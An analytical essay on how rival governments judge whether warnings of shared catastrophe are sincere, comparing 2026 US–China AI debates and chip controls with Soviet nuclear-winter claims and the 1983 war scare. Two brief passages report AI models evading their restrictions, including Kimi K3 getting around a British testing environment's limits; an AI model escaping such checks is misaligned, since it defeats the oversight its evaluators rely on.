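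Other Americans who fear AI would make their requests differently. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". The United States would then negotiate, and would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. A Chinese official would find this easier to believe than Amodei's plan, because the United States would give something up before asking China to.

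Washington could also use controls as a bargaining chip. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. If Washington promised to lift its controls once both sides had slowed, and China accepted, an unafraid American government would fall from 60 to 30. It would therefore have a stronger reason not to make the offer than if there had been no controls. The promise would be informative only if China believed it and might accept.

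### State policy or sales pitch?

Foreign governments may treat an American company's warning as American policy. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, even though the president disagreed with Amodei on the subject.

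The ministry's mistake is understandable. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent, the Treasury secretary, about the danger of a Chinese lead, and he asked the government to act. Other American executives had made similar requests. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* quotes a Chinese engineer who names four executives, including Amodei and Altman, and concludes that their calls for restrictions on China are about "picking sides". Foreigners also see American officials and companies using the same arguments. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America must win the AI race with China, and also cited Anthropic's Mythos model as showing the risks of advanced AI as well as its opportunities.

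Many critics, Chinese and American, instead see company warnings as marketing or lobbying. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, joked that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen and former colleague of Amodei, told the *Global Times* that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps out competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that cheap open-source Chinese models compete with Anthropic's. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

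In Paris, Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, as the Associated Press noted, and rules that large companies can afford may ruin small ones.

Some evidence counts against the marketing explanation. AI stocks plunged two days after Amodei's essay, and a company preparing for a stock market debut would not want that. Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that executives soften their language in the press but express fear in private (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). If he is right, their public warnings understate their fear, whereas someone using fear to sell a product would exaggerate it. But Coxon was describing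 private conversations that outsiders can't check, and a company may gain from a frightening reputation even if its shares fall for a week.

If Amodei wrote his essay to advertise Anthropic, the claim that it was a state plot is weaker. Liu thought such warnings served both company valuations and American geopolitical aims. They could serve both without any coordination between companies and the government. Liu also said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

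### The November chip rule

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, an American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips that they could not import, using data centers in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

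A government that feared losing control of AI would have good reasons to adopt this rule. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a British testing environment in August, and slower Chinese progress would give American companies more room to slow down too. The rule would make equally good sense to a government that feared only Chinese power, because the same chips can help design weapons and run cyberattacks. Many American officials probably have both fears.

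Suppose an American government that feared AI would adopt the rule 90% of the time, and one that worried only about China would adopt it 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 85%, or about 1.06. A Chinese analyst who saw a 50% chance that Washington feared AI should raise that estimate to only about 51% after the rule is adopted.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to control remote access to chips in September 2024, two years before the alarm over Coxon and Amodei. This timing is slight evidence that fear of China motivates the policy, though a policy can later gain supporters who have other reasons.

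The rule would have revealed more about Washington's motives if it had let Chinese companies rent chips on condition that outside inspectors tested their models for dangerous behavior. That would have suggested fear of AI, because a government worried only about Chinese power would want to deny them the chips however safe their models were.

The rule restricting China's remote access to American chips probably made it harder for Americans who fear AI to convince Beijing. In his essay, Amodei had asked Washington for such a restriction and for a slowdown of the American industry. Trump played down the idea of a slowdown, and two months later his government restricted remote access. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule, but a Chinese official who had called Amodei's plan containment could now point out that Washington had adopted the part aimed at China.

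## Nuclear winter: a scientific warning that also served a government

In the 1980s the Soviet Union warned the world about nuclear winter, which American scientists had described first and which would have harmed both countries. American analysts had to judge whether Moscow believed the warning or was only using it against American weapons. Several of their reports are now public, so readers can check their reasoning.

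### The science and its revisions

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, whose soot would rise high into the atmosphere, absorb sunlight and leave the surface dark and cold. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published an estimate of its effect on climate in *Science*. The paper became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

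The main TTAPS case was a 5,000-megaton war with 10,400 weapons, with about a fifth of the yield aimed at cities and industry. The fires would put 225 million tons of smoke into the air, according to the summary in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). For more than a week, less than 5% of normal sunlight would reach the ground in the northern mid-latitudes. Land temperatures would fall by up to 30°C and stay below freezing for about three months. TTAPS also calculated that just 100 megatons could have large effects if all of it fell on cities.

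These figures came from a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published revised estimates in *Foreign Affairs* from models that included the oceans and the rain that would wash out some of the smoke. They found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn", and considered a global apocalypse very unlikely, though they still expected serious damage to harvests.

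Later models again produced severe cooling. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov calculated that 150 million tons of soot would cool the Earth's surface by an average of 7 to 8°C for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. A committee of the US National Academies wrote in 2023, as quoted by Energy Skeptic, that many details about the soot remain uncertain.

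### The Soviet model

Stenchikov had worked on the problem from the start. In August 1983 he and Vladimir Aleksandrov, both of the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, presented the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter. They had adapted an American climate model from 1971 and taken their figures for the war and the smoke from Western papers. The CIA reported that their computer took 40 hours to simulate one year, which an American Cray-1 could have done in about eight minutes.

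Soviet scientists also made a large mistake by treating dust as if it were smoke and assuming that the two together absorbed all the sunlight (Goure, 1986, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*). Michael MacCracken, an American climate scientist, estimated that this error had the same effect as about 1,000 million tons of smoke, compared with the 225 million in TTAPS. The Soviet scientists projected that temperatures over the United States would drop by about 40°C, while Western models that included the oceans projected a drop of about 10°C.

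Soviet spokesmen called this work independent confirmation of the American result, and Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for it in *Foreign Affairs*. But two models that start from the same assumptions about smoke will tend to agree even if the assumptions are wrong. Suppose an American official gave nuclear winter a 30% chance of being real, and thought a model was three times as likely to show severe cooling if it was real than if it wasn't. TTAPS should have raised that estimate to 56%. A fully independent second model would have raised it to 79%, but the Soviet one should have left it only a little above 56%.

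Repeating someone else's evidence causes the same problem with AI. When Zhong Yan repeated Geoffrey Hinton's risk estimate in *Qiushi*, American readers could learn something about what Party members were being told, but nothing new about AI.

### The Soviet campaign

In the autumn of 1983, Soviet scientists presented their findings alongside Americans at a Washington conference with a television link to Moscow. They did so again that December at a forum that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield sponsored. Aleksandrov also testified before a congressional subcommittee. The campaign was part of a wider series of Soviet peace appeals, and its chief organizer was Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences.

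The Soviet speakers emphasized the 100-megaton case. If such a small attack could cause a nuclear winter, the limited nuclear war that Moscow accused Washington of planning would be suicidal. Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Center's deputy director, wrote in August 1984 that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to end life on Earth, which TTAPS had not claimed.

From 1985, Soviet media also used nuclear winter against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They argued that lasers in space could set fire to targets on the ground and so cause a nuclear winter themselves. They also argued that a few warheads would get through any shield, and that these would be enough to freeze the Americans who had survived the explosions. The second argument was reasonable if the 100-megaton figure was right.

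### How American analysts judged it

The CIA's assessment, prepared with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy, appeared in December 1984. Leon Goure, an analyst at a defense contractor, wrote two reports for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) was the first.

| Assessment | Did Soviet officials believe it? | Did they use it? |
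|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1984 | Leaders' private views unknown; they probably expected cold and darkness in some regions, but not the end of life | Yes, in a large and well-coordinated campaign aimed first at foreign scientists |
| Goure, 1985 | No sign that the scientific establishment truly did, though some scientists may have worried | Yes, primarily as a political opportunity |
| Goure, 1986 | Some scientists were genuinely interested; no visible effect on military thinking | Yes, and propaganda took priority over research |

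The evidence that the Soviet government used the nuclear winter warning is overwhelming, but the evidence about whether it believed the warning is much weaker. The CIA wrote that Soviet officials' public statements differed widely from their private beliefs, yet it admitted in the same document that it did not know what the leaders privately thought. Its evidence came mostly from scientists, who acknowledged errors in private but kept repeating the official line in public.

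Those scientists were exaggerating, but they may also have been afraid. Someone who privately expected a drop of 10°C could have announced 40°C and still believed that millions would starve. The CIA noted that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling could significantly damage crops in some areas.

The contrast between what Moscow told foreigners and what it told its own citizens is better evidence of a tactical motive. When scientists met in Leningrad in May 1984 to discuss the effects of nuclear war, the Soviet news agency TASS covered the meeting at length in English. Goure found that *Pravda* and *Izvestiya*, the main Soviet newspapers, did not mention it, though *Izvestiya* ran a long article on the subject that July.

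A government that believed in nuclear winter might also have kept quiet about it at home. In July 1984 a Soviet civil defense journal told instructors that knowledge of modern weapons must not "morally disarm our people". Beijing has a similar reason to keep quiet at home about the dangers of AI, because it wants officials to adopt the technology quickly. The alarming articles in *Qiushi* are therefore somewhat better evidence of fear than anything Moscow broadcast abroad.

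Moscow's failure to share data is harder to excuse. In November 1983 Sagan asked Soviet scientists for measurements of particles from their old nuclear tests and from large fires. Secrecy could explain why they sent nothing about the tests. But the Soviet press had reported enormous forest fires in the 1970s, and Goure could find no clear reason for withholding data on those fires. A frightened government that wanted to convince Washington would have had good reason to share the data. The CIA reported that senior Soviet officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments, and it thought Moscow might fear results that made its earlier claims look exaggerated.

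In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the error in the Soviet model and projected milder cooling. They published the correction in English, and Soviet writers went on citing the 1983 figures. Goure suspected that the correction was mainly meant to protect the Computing Center's reputation abroad. That seems too cynical about Stenchikov, who was still publishing on nuclear winter more than twenty years later, but it may be right about the officials who ignored the correction.

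The American analysts had their own biases. The Department of Energy helped prepare the CIA's assessment and built the nuclear warheads that the Soviet campaign opposed. The Pentagon paid for Goure's reports and deployed those warheads. Goure relied on published material and a few conversations with Soviet scientists. The CIA acknowledged in a footnote to its assessment that some Western scientists rejected its low opinion of the Soviet research.

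### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, made a more drastic accusation. He said in Pete Earley's *Comrade J* (2008) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had created the myth of nuclear winter. In the British writer Matt Ridley's retelling, KGB head Yuri Andropov ordered a doomsday report from the Academy of Sciences to encourage protests in West Germany against new American missiles. Soviet scientists supposedly produced it by applying Kirill Kondratyev's older work on desert dust storms to a nuclear war in Germany.

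Tretyakov did not take part in any of this. He relied on what colleagues had told him and on research at the KGB's training institute, where officers had reason to exaggerate their service's successes.

Documents from the time suggest that nuclear winter was not a KGB hoax. The CIA concluded that Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. The agency had every reason to expose a Soviet hoax, and it had questioned a scientist who had defected. It traced TTAPS to dust storms on Mars that the Mariner spacecraft had observed in the early 1970s. It also thought that Soviet scientists had probably got the basic information for their first report at a review of the TTAPS draft in Boston in April 1983, which they would hardly have needed to do if the KGB had planted the idea. Kondratyev, the source of the hoax in Tretyakov's story, told colleagues that Aleksandrov's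 conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

Lawrence Badash's history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) likewise traces the idea to Western research on Mars, volcanoes and the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. In August 1983, four months before TTAPS appeared in *Science*, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that a major war could cool the interiors of continents by up to 30°C. They described their results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Their work shows that the idea could survive examination by people with no wish to help Moscow, but it does not prove where the idea came from, because the Livermore group had also started from the *Ambio* article.

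It is plausible that the KGB helped to spread the idea of nuclear winter, which is a weaker version of Tretyakov's claim. MacCracken told the Pulitzer Center that during a visit to Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB. In March 1985 Aleksandrov vanished in Madrid after giving a talk on nuclear winter in Córdoba. Soviet propagandists hinted that Americans had silenced him.

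### Whether the fear changed Soviet conduct

Velikhov said that he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, defense minister and chief of the General Staff on nuclear winter. The CIA nevertheless expected that the research alone would not change Soviet weapons programs, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no American response to the danger. It added that Soviet officials would probably demand a standard of proof that nobody could meet, because nuclear winter would make the massive first strikes in their war plans suicidal.

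The CIA suggested watching Soviet food stocks. Soviet civil defense planned for about 30 days of survival while radioactive fallout decayed, but a nuclear winter could ruin a year's harvest, so a large increase in emergency food would have been an early sign that senior officials took the idea seriously. This was good evidence to look for because governments don't usually store food to impress foreigners. Goure found no sign in either report that nuclear winter had influenced civil defense, though he used only open sources and could have missed secret stockpiles.

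Unchanged missile programs are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. A leader who feared nuclear winter could still think that cutting only his own arsenal would invite attack, just as the fearful state in the payoff table keeps racing while its rival races. Suppose a government that believed in nuclear winter would have left its missile programs unchanged 80% of the time, and one that did not would have done so 95% of the time. An analyst who initially thought belief was 50% likely should have lowered that estimate only to about 46%.

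American conduct also suggests that unchanged war plans do not prove a government disbelieved in nuclear winter. President Reagan had called it "theoretically possible", as the National Security Archive (2022) records. Yet a study for the Pentagon found that American planners did not consider how much smoke their targets would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

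Later recollections suggest that the Soviets gave nuclear winter more thought than the earlier record shows. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled nuclear war for the Soviet military, told American interviewers after the Cold War that its analysts had discussed something like nuclear winter before the American papers appeared. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the Soviet and American models had been a strong stimulus to act against the arms race.

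Gorbachev's account flatters him, and he had other reasons to cut weapons, including a weak economy and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. But he took unilateral steps, and in 1987 he signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The CIA finished its assessment three months before he came to power. Even if it was right about the old leadership, it could have been a poor guide to the new one. Patell and Guest describe this danger, which arises when a state's type changes.

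### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion over nuclear winter came from treating three questions as one: whether the danger was real, whether the Soviet government believed in it, and whether it used the warning. Climate models and smoke measurements are evidence about the first question. Secret planning, food stocks and private conversations are evidence about the second, and broadcasts and conference speeches are mostly evidence about the third.

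In retelling the story, Ridley suggests that nuclear winter may have been fake from the beginning because the KGB was proud of it. The CIA and Goure avoided the error of treating political use of the hypothesis as evidence that it was false, since they declined to judge whether it was true. They were less careful about inferring from that use that Soviet scientists didn't believe it. Goure took the scientists' public unanimity as a sign that their purpose was political. It probably was, but they would have had to sound unanimous about an official position whether or not they believed it.

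The American government also cited nuclear winter in support of its policies. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), the defense secretary's report to Congress, accepted that the effect was possible and argued that existing policy, including the SDI missile shield, was the right response. Moscow cited nuclear winter as a reason against the shield. Both governments used the danger to defend policies they already had, so their statements are weak evidence of how much either one feared it. A year later, the auditing office of Congress reported that there was still no consensus on whether policy needed to change (GAO, 1986).

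Like nuclear winter, an AI catastrophe would cross borders. Most people know of either danger only through experts' models and arguments, and the experts disagree widely, so a government can choose the most frightening or most comforting estimate without inventing anything. Chinese officials who cite American scientists and accidents are doing what Soviet spokesmen did with TTAPS, and, like TTAPS, the evidence they cite may be sound.

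The comparison between nuclear winter and AI catastrophe fails because the dangers arise differently. Only a nuclear war would produce the soot that causes nuclear winter, so Soviet leaders could have fully believed the warning and gone on building missiles. They may have thought that more missiles made war less likely. Loss of control over AI could come from building and testing the technology, without any decision to attack. A government that fears this and continues is already running the risk, so it has a stronger reason than the Soviet Union had to change its own program.

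Researchers can also gather direct experimental evidence about AI, which they could not do for nuclear winter. Scientists could not burn a hundred cities to settle the dispute over soot, so they relied on forest fires and volcanoes. Laboratories can test whether a model evades its restrictions, and some models already have. A government that kept repeating an old worst-case figure after such tests contradicted it would be behaving as Soviet writers did after 1985.

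## Soviet peace appeals and the war scare of 1983

When Soviet officials took up nuclear winter in 1983, Moscow had been campaigning against nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. American analysts had learned to treat such campaigns as propaganda, often correctly. But the Soviet leadership may also have feared an American attack that year, and most of those analysts dismissed the signs of this fear as propaganda too.

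### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 a communist-led peace committee, which soon became the World Peace Council, met in Stockholm and called for a ban on atomic weapons and for treating the first government to use one as a war criminal. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb seven months earlier and had perhaps five, while the United States had about 300. A ban would have removed the weapon in which Moscow was far behind and left the large Soviet army in place.

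The organizers claimed between 273 million and about 500 million signatures, depending on the date. Most came from communist countries, where refusing to sign could be dangerous. The Soviet Union reported about 115 million, roughly its entire adult population. Millions in France and Italy signed too, and many were surely afraid of nuclear war.

Records made public after the Cold War show that Moscow directed the campaign. In November 1949 the Soviet official Mikhail Suslov told Europe's main communist parties to put the struggle for peace at the center of their work. The Soviet leadership also approved the instructions its delegates took to the movement's meetings. In 1989 the World Peace Council acknowledged that about 90% of its money had come from the Soviet Union.

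Stalin had good reason to fear American bombs, so Moscow's control of the campaign doesn't prove that he was unafraid. His actions are better evidence of whether he was. He kept building atomic weapons, and in the spring of 1950 he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, which risked war with the United States. The appeal didn't slow the American buildup either, and the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons by 1953.

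### The neutron bomb and the nuclear freeze

The campaign against the neutron bomb had more success. The bomb was a small nuclear warhead that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, so it could kill Soviet tank crews with less damage to nearby towns. After the *Washington Post* reported in June 1977 that the United States planned to build it, Soviet media called it a capitalist weapon that killed people and spared property. The World Peace Council held a week of protests that August. In January 1978 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to warn Western governments against the weapon, and a communist-led petition in the Netherlands gathered more than a million signatures.

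President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb in April 1978. The Soviet campaign against it probably helped, but Carter was uneasy about the weapon himself, and West Germany refused to be the only country in continental Europe to accept it. The CIA estimated that the Soviet campaign cost about $100 million. Beatrice de Graaf's *Stasi Operations in the Netherlands, 1979–89* (2008) uses East German files to show the limits of such influence. East Berlin cultivated the Dutch peace movement, but the movement's large church-based wing also criticized Soviet missiles and befriended East German dissidents.

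American officials then made the opposite mistake and saw Soviet influence in a movement that Americans had started. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote the nuclear freeze movement's founding document, which called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1982 President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement and that foreign agents had helped to instigate it.

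In December 1982 Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said its hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the American nuclear freeze movement. In a report released the next year, the FBI described Soviet attempts to influence the movement but did not believe that Moscow controlled it or had a dominant role. The Soviet government supported the freeze because it would have stopped new American missiles, but that motive is not evidence of whether American protesters were afraid.

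### Malenkov's retraction

The peace campaigns carried little political risk at home for Soviet officials because they blamed the West for the danger. Georgy Malenkov took a greater risk on 12 March 1954, when he warned that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. This contradicted Party doctrine, which held that such a war would destroy only capitalism. His colleagues made him return to the official line within about six weeks, but his rivals still used the statement against him at a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, and he lost the premiership the following month.

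Malenkov's fear had a basis in Soviet science. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes a paper drafted that same March by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, and other leading Soviet nuclear scientists. They warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible across the planet. The leadership received the paper but did not publish it.

Malenkov's statement was only one reason for his fall, since he was also losing a struggle for power. But he would have had little reason to make it if he had not been afraid. A foreigner who read only the official line after April 1954 would have concluded that Soviet leaders were confident of surviving a nuclear war, although some of them had just read that nobody might survive one.

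### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB, then under Yuri Andropov, began an intelligence operation called RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Its officers abroad had to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the outside advisers on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the operation. The KGB wanted to know about movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and it told its London office to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices.

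RYAN reports could frighten Moscow even when the officers who wrote them didn't believe them. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London officers working on RYAN thought an attack was near. They still had to report every two weeks, so they sent whatever they could find. Headquarters praised a report about a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting, because blood drives were on its list of preparations for war.

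Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to place new Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet specialists thought the missiles could arrive within five or six minutes of launch. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the staff tried out new procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert.

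The Soviets reacted unusually to Able Archer 83, making more than 36 reconnaissance flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising the readiness of American forces in response. He later admitted that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the extent of the Soviet alert.

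### The American estimate of May 1984

Six months later, American intelligence agencies reviewed these events in Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-10-84, *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1984). They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. They thought the talk of war was meant mainly to discredit American policies and encourage peace movements abroad.

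The agencies had several reasons for this. Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared for war, and Soviet diplomatic messages did not convey fear. Moscow had also avoided some confrontations, for example by warning its ships to stay away from American ones in the eastern Mediterranean and by doing nothing when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. The agencies thought Moscow's decision to alert only selected air units during Able Archer showed that it didn't expect an attack.

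The estimate also lists gaps in its evidence: inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, how they made decisions, and how they interpreted American exercises, and no detailed comparison of American and Soviet military movements. Its writers conceded that the war talk might conceivably reflect real worry about an attack, but they remained confident in their conclusion.

In June 1984 the director of central intelligence, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum that took the danger more seriously. Casey distinguished bluster from actions that carried serious domestic risks. The Soviet Union had stopped lending military trucks and troops for the harvest, lengthened military service and converted tractor factories to make tanks. Casey thought the Soviet expressions of concern looked more genuine because these steps risked angering consumers and soldiers. Reagan called the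 events "really scary".

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, was less convinced and asked why the Soviets had not raised such a fear through diplomatic channels. A second estimate in August repeated the May conclusion almost word for word.

Britain had also tried to warn Washington. The Advisory Board recounts that some American officials suspected the British Foreign Office of using the scare to make Reagan soften his rhetoric and delay the new missiles. They judged an ally's warning by who would benefit from it, as they did with Moscow's.

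### The review of 1990

More evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain. He escaped from the Soviet Union in 1985 and brought documents about RYAN. In 1988 American analysts accepted that the operation had grown out of high-level political concern, but they put this in a tightly restricted annex that few policymakers saw. The Advisory Board began its own review after Perroots complained in January 1989 that the agencies had never treated the episode properly. It read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

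The Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders had probably come to believe that an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that the 1984 estimates had been overconfident. It faulted the argument about selected air units because analysts had assumed that units on which they had no information had not raised their readiness. Some intelligence officials told the Board that Moscow might have been preparing quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared.

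The Board thought the agencies should have set out three explanations: a propaganda campaign, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of attack. For each, they should have estimated how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The criticism is a little harsh, since the May estimate did compare several hypotheses, but it said little about what would happen if its preferred one was wrong.

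The Board's assessment also had weaknesses. The Board relied on Western records and defectors, and some of its confidence came from information that nobody in Washington had in 1984. It had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets but admitted that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

### The historians' dispute

The review became public in October 2015, after a twelve-year effort by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the review the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real, because the reviewers had seen all the American intelligence files. It also points to parts of the NATO exercises that could have looked like preparations for war. A radio-silent airlift had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in autumn 1983, and some aircraft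 had taxied out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* also describes a world on the edge of nuclear war.

The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that this account depends too heavily on American documents and on Gordievsky. He used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet archives. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters told East Berlin that the alliance was not preparing for war. The Soviet Politburo mostly discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 and 24 November, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.

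Miles also describes RYAN as an unfinished research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The KGB did not settle its final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. This is good evidence against the idea that a RYAN computer raised the alarm, but weaker evidence that the rest of the operation was not yet running, because KGB officers were already receiving orders and filing reports in 1983.

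The two sides also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says that the Warsaw Pact lifted it on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes. Commanders who feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack would hardly have relaxed then. But the Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces suspended ordinary flights until 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and returned to normal by the 11th.

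Records released in February 2021 strengthened the case that the Soviet alert was serious. Jones and Hoffman's *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (2021) reports that fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) adds that the CIA, in its response to Perroots, had acknowledged intelligence failures and the possibility of serious escalation. A month later, Miles still maintained that the scare was a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

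The new records are American intelligence about Soviet forces, so they are better evidence of what some units did than of what Andropov or the Politburo believed. A commander can load bombs as a precaution without expecting to use them. Many former Soviet officials, including Gorbachev and the deputy chief of the General Staff, denied that Able Archer had alarmed the leadership. They would have known, but they also had reason not to admit to panic. The KGB's archives remain mostly closed, and access to American records has recently worsened. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* that the State Department had removed 15 pages on the exercise from an official history.

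There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American military superiority and that parts of their air force took Able Archer seriously, but not that the Politburo considered striking first. In 1981, Andropov had told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In *H-Diplo Article Review 1024* (2021), the political scientist Joseph Torigian largely agrees with Miles about Able Archer but asks how much more dangerous a different incident might have been in such a tense year.

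### Two kinds of error

A government that believes a feigned fear may give up something valuable, though the loss can be small. Carter's decision delayed the neutron bomb for three years, until Reagan ordered its production in 1981, and left the rest of the American arsenal in place. A three-year delay in AI could matter much more if the leading state was only a year or two ahead.

A government that dismisses a rival's real fear may frighten it further. If Soviet commanders did suspect an attack in November 1983, an American alert in response to theirs could have seemed to confirm their suspicion. The Advisory Board thought that it would have been reasonable in 1984 to consider propaganda the most likely explanation, but that the most dangerous mistake would have been to wrongly rule out real fear.

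In the payoff table, the effect of each error depends on how likely the receiver thinks AI catastrophe is. A receiver that puts the chance at 20% loses 20 points if it slows down for a rival that was feigning fear and races on (−170 instead of −150). It loses 120 points if it races against a rival that was sincere and has slowed down (−90 instead of 30). A receiver that puts the chance at 1% loses 39 points from the first error but gains 51 from the second.

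The table leaves out the Board's worry that a frightened rival may attack. Suppose the unafraid receiver would lose 500 points if its AI projects were attacked. If ignoring the rival's fear raises the chance of an attack by more than about 10 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds the gain of 51. A government that sees little danger in AI itself can therefore still have reason to care whether its rival is afraid.

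A government can often calm a frightened rival without granting its demands, so the danger of dismissing real fear does not let a rival win whatever it wants by pretending to be afraid. Canceling the Pershing II missiles would have given the Soviets what they were campaigning for, but Perroots's decision not to raise the alert conceded nothing and carried little risk for the United States if they were bluffing. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Washington should tell the Soviets nobody intended to attack them, without "being in any way soft on them". Torigian notes that Reagan's belief in the scare helped push him toward a more stable relationship with Moscow, which was a benefit even if the belief was wrong.

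### Which clues could have helped

| Clue | Peace campaigns | War scare | Use to analysts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's gain if believed | Fewer Western weapons | Fewer Western weapons | None |
| Public warnings | Loud | Loud | None |
| Secret orders | Told communists to spread the message | Told spies to look for an attack | Strong, but few officials saw them |
| Sacrifices at home | Small | Disrupted harvests, longer military service | Some, though a planned buildup could also require them |
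| Military behavior | Weapons programs continued | Some air units on alert, no general mobilization | Ambiguous |
| Tone of diplomacy | Repeated the public warnings | Little sign of fear | Weak |

The history of Soviet propaganda misled many analysts. The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* describes a meeting where participants compared the Soviet talk of war with campaigns of the 1920s, the late 1940s and the early 1950s, which they thought Moscow had run mostly to manipulate opinion. One participant disagreed strongly. The comparison was a reasonable starting point because the Stockholm Appeal had been such a campaign. But a government that has exaggerated a danger can later come to fear it, and it will probably express that fear through the same newspapers and slogans.

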